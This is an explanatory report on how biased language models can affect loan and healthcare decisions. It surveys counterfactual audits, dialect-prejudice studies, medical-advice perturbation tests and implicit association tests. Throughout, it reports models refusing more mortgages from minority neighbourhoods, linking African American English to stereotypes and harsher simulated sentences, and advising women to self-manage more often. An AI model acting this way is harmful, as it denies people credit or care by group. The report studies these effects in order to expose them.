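# How Biased Language Models Lead to Unfair Loan and Healthcare Decisions

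## Two kinds of harm, and where language models touch loans and care

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. It can answer questions, summarise a file or give a verdict on a case. The text contains stereotypes about race, sex, religion, disability and other traits, and models learn some of them. Lenders and hospitals have begun to use language models for some of their work. When a model's output helps decide who gets a loan, a test or a treatment, these stereotypes can lead to a person being denied one. Almost all the evidence on how this happens comes from simulated decisions, in which a researcher writes or borrows a case file, asks a model to decide it, and counts the answers.

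*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on real mortgage applications from HMDA data, the public records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Each file gave the applicant's income, the loan amount, and the ratios of debt to income and of loan to house value. It also gave the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area and the percentage of its residents who belong to minorities. The researchers gave the model every file twice, once unchanged and once with only the neighbourhood figures replaced by those of a mostly white district of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 54.7% of the unchanged files from majority-Hispanic districts in New York State, and 34.0% of the same files with the figures of a mostly white district.

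Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, changed the applicant's name instead. They built 1,500 pairs of invented applications, matched on credit score, income and loan. One application in each pair had a name associated with Black Americans, and the other had a name associated with white Americans. Google's Gemma-3-12B, the main model they studied, approved both groups at about the same rate. So whether a model treats two people alike may depend on the model and on which detail reveals their group.

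The first result calls for some caution because Agarwal and colleagues used only applications that a real lender had already turned down. Their figures show a model deciding the same case differently depending on the neighbourhood, which is bad in itself, but they do not show creditworthy people losing loans.

### Representational and allocational harm

A representational harm lies in how a system portrays a group, for example through a stereotype, whether or not anyone loses a resource. An allocational harm occurs when members of a group unfairly lose a resource or opportunity, such as credit or medical care. The distinction dates from 2017. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) credits Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach with the first discussion of allocational harm in machine learning. Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, presented both ideas to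 a wide audience in a 2017 conference keynote, "The Trouble with Bias".

According to Gizmodo's report of the talk, Crawford said that an allocative harm occurs "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Her hypothetical example was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harm, she said, "can take place regardless of whether resources are being withheld", and her example was Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. She also described how one harm may lead to the other. Latanya Sweeney had reported in 2013 that a web search for a Black-sounding name tended to bring up advertisements for criminal background checks. The advertisement itself demeans the group. If an employer searches for an applicant's name, sees the advertisement and hires somebody else, the applicant also loses a job.

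*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harms as "often upstream" of allocational ones, and *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) similarly says they are often at the root. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, go further and call allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias. That seems too strong. Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma-3 distinguished markedly between the Black-named and white-named files internally but approved them equally, so a model can carry the association without acting on it. A group can also lose out when no stereotype is involved, as happened with a hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019.

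For a long time, researchers mostly assumed the connection without testing it. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, add that all four dealt with gender bias in classifying people's occupations, a task separate from real employment decisions. By contrast, 50 papers gave stereotyping as a motive and 58 proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues noticed that researchers tended to measure a stereotype, then justify the work by an effect on résumé filtering that they imagined but did not measure. They objected to this partly because it treats the stereotype as important only for what it might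 lead to, when it is a harm in its own right.

This was partly excusable, since *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* described language systems as late as 2023 as "not typically used to allocate opportunities or resources", and real losses are hard to observe from a laboratory. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* proposed comparing a model's performance across groups, on the expectation that differences would lead to harm later. Cyberey and colleagues have since cast doubt on a related expectation by showing that common measures of bias in a model's scores can be poor predictors of who is selected.

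### From cue to outcome

Several things must happen before a stereotype leads to someone being denied a loan. The file must contain a cue, which is anything that signals the person's group, such as a stated label, a name, an address, a dialect or a writing style. Some cues are proxies, meaning that they look neutral but correlate with group membership, as a neighbourhood does. The model must then link the cue to something relevant to the case, such as unreliability with money or a tendency to exaggerate pain. This link must change the model's output, which may be a number, a place in a ranking or a higher probability of writing "deny". This report calls each of these a score. A rule, such as a cut-off or a fixed number of places, turns the score into a decision. A loan officer or a doctor may review the decision and uphold or reverse it. The outcome is what the person finally gets or doesn't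 get.

The chain can break at any of these points, as it did between association and score in Tripathy and Buckmann's main test. It can also amplify bias. When places are few, a slight difference in scores may decide who falls just below the cutoff, which is why Cyberey and colleagues stress the difference between a prediction and the decision people make with it. Human review could reduce bias or worsen it. Cyberey and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on a model's predictions in fields they did not know well, and experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which an algorithm's risk scores worsened racial disparities in human decisions. An audit that stops at the model's answer therefore tests only the first part of the chain and leaves out the reviewer and the outcome.

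### Testing with matched cases

Both mortgage tests are counterfactual audits. The auditor gives a model the same case several times and changes only the detail that signals the person's group, so that detail must have caused any systematic change in the answer. Tripathy and Buckmann took their design from an experiment published in 2004 by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers fictitious résumés under Black-sounding and white-sounding names and compared the replies. The method suits software better than people, because a loan officer would notice the same file arriving twice, whereas a model that starts afresh with each prompt has no record of the earlier ones.

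Agarwal and colleagues built 8,373 pairs of files this way and tested four models on them, each under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 decisions. They analysed the decisions with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose two versions received different answers, because matching answers carry no information about a difference. If the neighbourhood makes no difference, the model should refuse the minority version in about half of these pairs and the white version in the other half. A large imbalance is evidence of an effect.

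An auditor has to watch especially for chance variation and for what a cue conveys besides group membership. Many models give varying answers to the same prompt, and this variation, the noise floor, can look like bias to anyone who runs each case once. Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem by making each model always give its most likely continuation, which makes the audit repeatable but less like a product whose output varies. A district's figures include its income as well as its racial composition. Agarwal and colleagues matched the two districts on relative income to within 10%, so a small economic difference may remain in some pairs.

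US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. Swapping a name is a fairly direct test for disparate treatment. The neighbourhood test is harder to classify because Agarwal and colleagues call the neighbourhood a facially neutral proxy, but their prompt states the district's minority percentage. A model that reacts to that number is reacting to something very close to race. An address alone would have been a subtler cue and might have produced a smaller gap.

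A counterfactual audit is also poor at detecting disparate impact. Suppose a model gives lower scores to all applicants with gaps in employment, and these gaps are more common in one group. Changing the name on an application doesn't change the score, so the audit finds no bias even though the group receives fewer loans.

### How lenders and doctors decide without a model

Institutions that adopt language models already make decisions that differ by group. The *Summary of 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives denial rates for conventional first mortgages, which have no government backing, to buy a home the applicant will live in. In 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants, nearly three times the 5.8% rate for non-Hispanic white applicants. They refused 12.0% of Hispanic white applicants and 9.0% of Asian applicants.

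That ratio does not measure discrimination, and the CFPB warns against reading it that way, because the HMDA data omit some legitimate considerations of credit risk. Statistical controls can rule out some innocent explanations, but not all. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, analysed more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024 and controlled for differences between applicants, loans, lenders and neighbourhoods. Black borrowers were still 78% more likely than white borrowers to be refused. This figure comes from a logistic regression, which ordinarily yields odds, so the difference in probability is probably somewhat smaller. Black borrowers were also 41% more likely to have an incomplete application and 13% more likely to withdraw, so part of the disparity arises before any lender refuses an application. Agarwal and colleagues cite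 earlier work that still found racial gaps after adjusting for credit score, income, debt, loan amount and the value of the house.

Figures for 2024 look similar, though they vary with the loans counted. MBA Newslink's *Inside the 2024 HMDA Data* puts refusal rates for purchase loans at 18% for Black borrowers and 9% for non-Hispanic white borrowers. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *The State of Equitable Homeownership 2025* (2025) reports much higher rates, presumably because it covers a wider range of loans. Its rates are 27.11% for Black applicants, 26.24% for American Indian and Alaska Native applicants, 22.07% for Latino applicants, 16.54% for white applicants and 14.34% for Asian applicants.

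Medicine also has a record of bias, and researchers most often cite the treatment of pain. In *Ethnicity and Analgesic Practice*, Todd, Deaton and colleagues (2000) reviewed the records of 217 patients who had come to an Atlanta emergency department with broken arms or legs. Doctors gave painkillers to 74% of the white patients and 57% of the Black patients, although the notes recorded similar complaints of pain. The study covered only one department, but Lee and colleagues (2019) pooled US emergency-department studies and also found that Black patients were less likely to receive painkillers than white patients.

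These disparities matter because models learn from records and writing that contain them, and because they are the proper baseline for judging a model's performance. A lender deciding whether to use a model is choosing between it and the lender's current staff, and neither is likely to be perfectly even-handed. Few audits make that comparison. Agarwal and colleagues report that Cook and Kazinnik did, and found that gaps between simulated applicants of different stated race were larger than the historical gaps.

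Software caused serious allocational harm in hospitals before they had language models. Many US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores and medical records for the patients of a large hospital. The algorithm used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how much care they would need. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. At the score for automatic entry to the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

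It was an ordinary predictive model that processed no text and so had learned no stereotypes from it. Race was not among its inputs, so a counterfactual audit that changed the patient's recorded race would have found no difference. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) tentatively suggests a further explanation, that the people who ran the system may not have understood it well enough to check it. That could be right, but the direct cause was the choice to predict cost.

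### Which uses are real

A language model can be used in a decision about a loan or a patient in six ways. It can read documents, for instance to pull an income figure from a payslip. It can summarise a file, in which case the next reader doesn't see what it left out. It can give a score. It can recommend an approval or a treatment. It can draft the reasons for a decision somebody has already made, which for a US mortgage refusal means choosing among nine standard denial reason codes. Or it can act as an agent, carrying out a series of steps on its own, from fetching the documents to writing to the customer. Only scoring, recommending and some agent work look like decisions, but a slanted summary can do as much damage as a slanted score and is much harder to spot.

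Surveys of "AI" do not measure how common any of these is. Agarwal and colleagues cite figures showing that 38% of mortgage lenders had adopted AI in 2024, and that 63% of the adopters relied on outside suppliers for tasks such as classifying documents, underwriting (judging whether to grant the loan) and scoring risk. The European Banking Authority (EBA) report *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) says 92% of EU banks deploy AI. Both adoption figures count every sort of AI, including statistical methods that banks used long before chatbots existed. ECB Banking Supervision, the European Central Bank's supervisory arm, reported in November 2025 that banks mainly used models built from decision trees for credit scoring, but it had spoken to only a small sample of banks and cautioned against generalising. The EBA's *Special topic* on artificial intelligence describes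 general-purpose AI, which includes language models, as still in experimentation and early adoption in EU banks.

Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England give a reason for this. Language models are "not standard as standalone credit risk models" because they usually predict less well than established methods on tables of figures. They have an advantage with text, so several studies propose hybrids in which a language model extracts information from documents and a conventional model does the scoring. A bias in the extraction would then enter the scoring model as an ordinary-looking number.

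If the vendors are right, language models are more a part of daily work in the American mortgage trade than the European reports suggest. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes agents that review documents, assess risk and deal with borrowers. Its main example is MAYA, an agent from Tavant, a software company whose platform serves more than 400,000 borrowers. An estate agent can prompt MAYA to write a pre-approval letter for a named buyer and amount. The article draws on what Tavant told another trade publication, and it does not explain whether the language model calculates the amount or only writes the letter after a conventional system has calculated it, which is the most important detail for the question of bias. On this evidence, US lenders use language models for document handling, customer messages and letters, but it is not established that they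 use a language model alone for scoring.

The industry's own rules do not settle the question either. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two companies that buy mortgages from US lenders on a large scale, issued AI governance requirements in December 2025 and April 2026. According to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*, Fannie Mae's requirements took effect on 6 August 2026 and cover all AI and machine learning. *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders* (Wolak, 2026) reported that the Mortgage Bankers Association has recommended keeping a person involved in decisions. In May 2025, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, listed credit decisions among the uses of AI in finance and named biased lending as a risk, but it too covered AI in general rather than only language models.

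The clearest uses of language models in medicine are writing and summarising. Ziems and colleagues discuss models that help physicians take clinical notes, and point out that these tools affect patients who never use them directly. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou writes that many common patient portals now show AI-generated summaries, risk scores and diagnostic flags as a normal part of care. Language models have also begun to make recommendations. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a model that checked clinicians' decisions during real visits at a chain of clinics in Nairobi and alerted them to possible errors, but left the final decision to the clinician.

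The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state regulators, reported in May 2025 that 84% of the health insurers it surveyed used AI or machine learning. Like the banking figures, this one does not show how many use language models in coverage decisions. Consumer chatbots are language models, and OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about their health. A chatbot does not refuse anyone treatment, but it can tell one person to go to a hospital tonight and another with the same symptoms to wait, without a clinician or reviewer ever seeing the exchange.

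None of these audits and reports traces the refusal of a real loan or treatment to a language model's bias. That is weak evidence that it has not happened, because the audits simulate decisions and could not have detected it. To prove a case, an investigator would need the file as the model received it, the model's version, the lender's or hospital's instructions to it, and some record of what the human reviewer did, and would then have to run the file again with the cue changed. A refused applicant normally has only a letter giving a few reasons. Obermeyer and colleagues could document a loss to real patients because they had both the algorithm's scores and the medical records. Researchers who have audited mortgage decisions by language models have had no comparable data from a lender.

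## How a model picks up a person's group without being told

A lender or hospital can delete the race and sex fields from a file before a language model reads it, but the rest of the file still correlates with both. The model has learned associations with first names, ZIP codes and turns of phrase from its training text. It may infer from such a cue that a person is Black or a woman, and the inference may change its answer. A cue can also change the answer directly, without any inference about the group, and the change still affects the people who have that name or write that way.

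### Names

Most files contain a name. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) built synthetic profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. They varied only the first name and surname, to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. When they checked the names, they found that the names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly.

First names alone are a weaker signal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put a first name in the kind of note a chatbot keeps about its user, added a request for advice, and asked the model whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 8.6% to 35.6% of prompts with typically Black names, depending on which published list the names came from. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 4.7% to 11.2%. The missing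 surname probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, and the option of answering "unknown" may explain some of it too.

Names also signal social class, and some are more familiar than others. If a model offers Tyrone a smaller loan than Greg, it may be because the model associates the name Tyrone with Black Americans or with poverty, or because the name was rarer in its training text. Morla and colleagues concede that no name-based audit can fully separate race, class and familiarity. In their check, the class a name suggested correlated with the race it suggested, so they treat any disparity as a response to everything the name conveys.

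This objection weakens the claim that race caused the difference, but it does little to justify the model's behavior. A loan application already states the applicant's income, so there is no good reason to penalize a name that suggests poverty. If most such names are Black names, the penalty will fall mostly on Black applicants. A white applicant with such a name might lose out too, and an audit that compares only typically Black names with typically white ones would miss that. That kind of audit also reveals little about how the model treats Black Americans whose names are not distinctive.

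Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that an auditor who uses only one name per group cannot tell a quirk of the name from an effect of the group. They used two names per group in their audit of pain treatment. They also compared names with stated labels, reasoning that a label such as "Black" might lead an instruction-tuned model to give a more guarded answer than a name would. In the four open-weight models of their first study, no difference survived correction for multiple comparisons with either names or labels.

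### Addresses and neighbourhood figures

Many American cities are so segregated that a model can guess a person's race fairly well from their address, if it has learned who lives where. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, asked seven models to recommend ZIP codes to home buyers in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York, and varied the buyer's stated race. Even when given no other details about the buyer, some models steered Black and white buyers towards ZIP codes with more residents of their own race in all four cities. They did the same to Hispanic buyers in every city except Houston. These models must therefore already associate ZIP codes with the race of their residents.

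The experiment by Samad and colleagues started with race and looked at place. A model reading a loan file would have to infer race from place, which is plausible but was not tested, and the steering they found varied a good deal between models and cities. Some files make this inference unnecessary. Those in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage audit, for example, stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage. A mortgage lender can hardly delete the address, since it has to value the house.

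### Dialect

Many, but not all, Black Americans speak African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, it uses "be" for things that happen regularly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether the dialect alone would bring out racial stereotypes in language models.

Researchers adapted a technique from sociolinguistics called the matched guise, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers placed each text in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability that the model gave to various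 adjectives as the next word. They counted an adjective as a stereotype of African American English speakers if it was more probable after the African American English versions than after the standard ones. No prompt mentioned race. The researchers also ran the test on unpaired tweets, which differ in subject as well as dialect, as real applicants' writing does, and the results largely agreed.

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies beginning in 1933 in which Americans chose traits from a list to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that the older models GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three adjectives were also among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Hofmann and colleagues scored how favourable the adjectives were and found the models'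 associations more negative than any recorded in the human studies. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive stereotypes, but their strongest associations with the dialect were all negative.

The dialect also affected simulated decisions, though none concerned loans or medical treatment. When the researchers asked the models to match speakers with occupations, the jobs most associated with African American English included cook, soldier and guard, and those least associated with it included psychologist, professor and economist. In a hypothetical trial for an unspecified crime, with the defendant's text as the only evidence, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases,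 respectively. These trials are very artificial, because a tweet is no evidence of guilt and the models had little besides style to go on. That makes the test sensitive to dialect, but the percentages can't be used to predict decisions in a real court.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard English could not explain the effect. Each of eight features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", evoked the stereotypes on its own, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

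Larger models processed the dialect better but showed stronger covert prejudice. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model accordingly, made overt stereotypes more favourable but had little effect on covert ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which lacked this training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For covert stereotypes it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the gap between overt and covert attitudes widened. The researchers' explanation is that developers know to remove open racism from training data and answers, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

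That study's newest model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its numbers are out of date, but newer models still show the prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the standard versions scored better on nearly every trait, though mostly by small to moderate margins. The gap in how articulate the tweets were rated was among the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. The models may have been partly judging grammar rather than character, since the prompts asked about the tweet and not its author.

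The gap generally grew when a model rated both versions side by side, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3, although other versions of Llama did not consistently show this. A bank that asks a model to rank applicants might therefore get more biased results than it would expect from testing the model on one application at a time. Naming the dialect in the prompt did not remove the bias, and it increased the bias in side-by-side ratings for two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues, but the tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues measured overt attitudes by asking about African Americans, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and still showed the model the tweet.

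Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, ran a much smaller replication that included Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They used 15 pairs of sentences, each with one version in African American English and one in standard English, and had the model pick three adjectives from a list of six for each version. It picked "lazy" for ten of the African American English versions and three of the standard ones, and "intelligent" for seven of the African American English versions and fourteen of the standard ones. When asked whether the writer was a janitor or a software engineer, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 African American English versions, while the standard versions split 8 to 7. The other two models, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini, showed little or no difference on the job question. Fifteen pairs are far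 too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a commercial model from late 2025 could still produce the old stereotypes.

Models show a milder form of the preference when they continue a text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that after a sentence in the dialect, five of six models preferred a continuation in standard English to an equally valid one in the dialect.

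### Writing style and command of English

People also differ in how carefully, confidently and formally they write. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues edited just over 200 patient messages in nine ways each, none of which should have changed the medical facts. Besides the edits in the table below, they added exclamation marks and put messages entirely in lower or upper case. Four models, including GPT-4 and a specialised medical model, answered the messages. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

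The table shows how often the advice on managing at home changed, and how often it changed towards less care. All figures are percentage points above the noise floor, which the researchers measured by rerunning the unedited messages.

| Edit | Patients it stands for | Advice changed | Changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | Women | 7.82 | 5.15 |
| Gender removed | Non-binary patients and others who use gender-neutral pronouns | 7.38 | 3.07 |
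| Uncertain language | People with health anxiety | 9.78 | 3.01 |
| Colourful language | People with a dramatic manner | 12.93 | 6.52 |
| Typing errors | People with limited English or little skill with computers | 7.01 | 0.96 (not significant) |
| Extra spaces | People with limited English or little skill with computers | 6.40 | 3.55 |

Across all nine edits, the advice changed 7.3 percentage points more often than the noise floor, and shifted towards less care 4.6 points more often. Where the researchers could compare the advice with clinicians' answers, mistaken shifts towards less care rose by 4.1 points. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but that figure seems to include any change in advice, not only shifts towards less care.

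The evidence about people with limited English is weaker than the summaries suggest. Typing errors changed the models' advice on managing at home about as often as most other edits did, but not clearly towards less care. They did make the models 1.9 points less likely to recommend seeing a clinician. Typing errors are also a crude imitation of second-language writing, where wrong words and missing tenses are probably more common than stray spaces. None of the messages tested came from people writing in a second language.

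In cases chosen so that gender was medically irrelevant, the models wrongly told women to stay at home more often than they told men. The researchers also removed the gender markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and compared its advice for patients it took to be women with its advice for those it took to be men. The advice still differed, so removing the markers had not made it independent of perceived gender.

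*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), for instance, instructed a model to make the patient sound more unsure, and a doctor could reasonably treat an unsure patient as a slightly different case. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, therefore compared five models with ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of one case. On cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the edit, the physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2.

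However, the direction of the errors had changed. Most models in this later study recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the edits often made that worse. The models were still sensitive to style, but they did not show a general tendency to send informal writers home.

### Life history

What people say about their lives can reveal their group as much as how they write. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinical voice, in the voice of a patient under financial and work strain, and in the voice of a patient who spoke of family and tradition and used bodily metaphors. They told the model not to use demographic labels. Twelve open-weight models chose the right answer 63.5% of the time on average for the clinical version, 54.6% for the patient under strain and 53.1% for the patient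 with the cultural framing.

In one case, a patient with a form of dementia reported not seeing phantoms or spirits, where the clinical version used the phrase "no hallucinations". Eight of eleven models diagnosed the clinical version correctly, but eight of eleven diagnosed the patient's version as Lewy body dementia, a disease known for visual hallucinations.

The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and usually contained extra details, and the researchers had generated them with a setting that allows more variation. In 84 of the retellings by patients under strain, the generator had appended the original case word for word. The models still did 6.8 points worse on these than on the clinical versions, so missing facts cannot fully explain the gap. Singh and colleagues claim only that models are sensitive to such retellings. They do not show that a model inferred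 anyone's class or ethnicity, and a wealthy patient who uses metaphors could confuse a model just as much.

In a hospital file, the clinician's notes may reveal a patient's group. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) examines differences in the content and wording of clinical notes that predict a patient's race, and links them to different model recommendations. The signal can be weak. An earlier attempt it cites to predict race from another hospital's notes ranked a random pair of white and non-white patients correctly only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Young and Matthews also cite work in which nine open-weight models picked up demographic identity from the prose of résumés that no longer stated it.

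### When cues disagree

If a cue affected a model's answer only by revealing a person's group, two cues for the same group should have similar effects. Tonneau and colleagues tested this with 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about symptoms, starting salaries and legal problems, where the right answer did not depend on race or sex. They signalled race with a first name, a translation into African American English, earlier conversations by real users, or a plain label. For each prompt, they subtracted the answer without a cue from the answer with one, and correlated these differences across cues.

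Different lists of Black names produced nearly identical shifts, with a correlation of 0.99. The shifts from names and labels correlated at 0.84, but dialect's shifts correlated with the other cues' at only 0.49. The type of cue evidently mattered more than the group it pointed to, since shifts from Black and white versions of the same cue correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.66 for different cues to the same group.

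Even the direction of bias depended on the cue. The researchers tested three models on three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue indicated better outcomes for Black users and another indicated worse ones, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. Cues for sex also conflicted in this way in eight combinations. Where cues disagreed, the researchers used the majority direction as a reference. A single cue gave the opposite direction in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for sex. With so many prompts, even small differences become statistically clear, so a reversal does not necessarily mean that a model is strongly biased in both directions.

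The models' guesses about race explain part of this. GPT-5.2 recognised a Black user from a label 99.3% of the time, from dialect 9.7% of the time, and from earlier conversations less than 2% of the time. Cues also change other features of the text, such as its reading level, which earlier conversations raise and the dialect translations lower. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations, and the model's guess about race in seven. OLMo2-7B never guessed "Black" from the dialect, yet its answers showed the largest dialect disparities of the three models, so a developer who checked only whether it could identify Black users would have missed those disparities.

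The dialect prompts came from a machine translation that a native speaker reviewed. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, synthetic versions of the dialect tend to understate the effects of real speech, so the actual disparities may be larger. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people really use and reporting each result separately. Under that approach, a lender whose customers message a chatbot would test dialect as well as names.

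## How learned associations reach a decision inside the model

A cue can affect a decision only if the model has learned to associate it with something. The model begins learning these associations in pretraining, when it predicts the next word in billions of passages and a program slightly adjusts its internal numbers after every error. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does, the adjustments make the model more likely to write "she" next. The model learns that banks charge interest and doctors prescribe drugs through the same process, so developers cannot simply switch it off for groups of people. The review *AI biases as asymmetries* describes parts of a model's internal machinery as "a record of asymmetries in word co-occurrence".

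*How far can bias go?* (2024) compared how often occupations were linked with men or women in Dolma, the training text of the open model OLMo, with the gender OLMo gave to people in those occupations. The match was clearest in construction, where women were under-represented.

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers; Gemma-3-12B has 48. For each word or piece of a word, the model keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state, which every layer updates. Layers also carry information forward from earlier words, so by the end of a loan file the last hidden state contains traces of the applicant's name, income and credit score. The model converts that state into a probability for each possible next word. The name therefore changes the decision only if later layers use its trace to raise or lower the probability of "deny".

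### What instruction tuning changes

A pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it on example answers and often on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Both kinds of training score only the model's written answers, so the model can learn to stop writing a stereotype that its hidden states still encode.

Several comparisons of models before and after tuning fit this account. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's choice between two occupations depended on whether a sentence said "he" or "she". Tuning reduced the bias somewhat, but the pattern across 40 occupations hardly changed, with correlations above 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) similarly found that a model that reads images already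 had lopsided gender associations after pretraining, and that tuning amplified them.

Tuning can also increase bias. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) used prompts in which a named person discloses a gender identity. Tuning first on example answers and then on preferences increased bias against transgender and nonbinary people in most models, whereas tuning on preferences alone usually reduced it. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose that tuning makes a model less aware of race, which increases its implicit bias. On that account, a model that doesn't register race in a text won't apply what it has learned about avoiding racism. This is nearly the opposite of keeping the information but ignoring it, though both could happen in different models or with different cues.

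Developers also seem to have reduced some biases more than others when tuning their models. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), recent models completed sentences with stereotypes in 36% of cases about race and 42% about religion, the two subjects with the most benchmarks. The figure was 55% for caste and 69% for socioeconomic status. This matters for credit decisions because a name or address may suggest poverty as well as race.

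### Testing the associations that remain

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, looked for stereotypes in models that pass ordinary bias tests. On one such test, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information 98% of the time. The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups with words. Their version gives a model two names, say Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half about weddings and half about office work. The model must write one of the names after each word. The score is

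(share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about office work) − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. If Julia gets five wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

Eight models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude 3, showed stereotypes on 19 of the 21 subjects tested. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. That example probably overstates the racial content, because the colour black has long had gloomy associations in English. The associations were weaker when the test used African names. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) gave the test to seven mostly newer models in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories they tended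 to pair negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

In the second test, a model wrote short profiles of two people and then decided which of two roles to give each, such as leading a workshop on weddings or one on management. The results were again stereotyped on 19 of 21 subjects, though less strongly than in the word test. Models refused about 20% of these requests but none of those for word lists.

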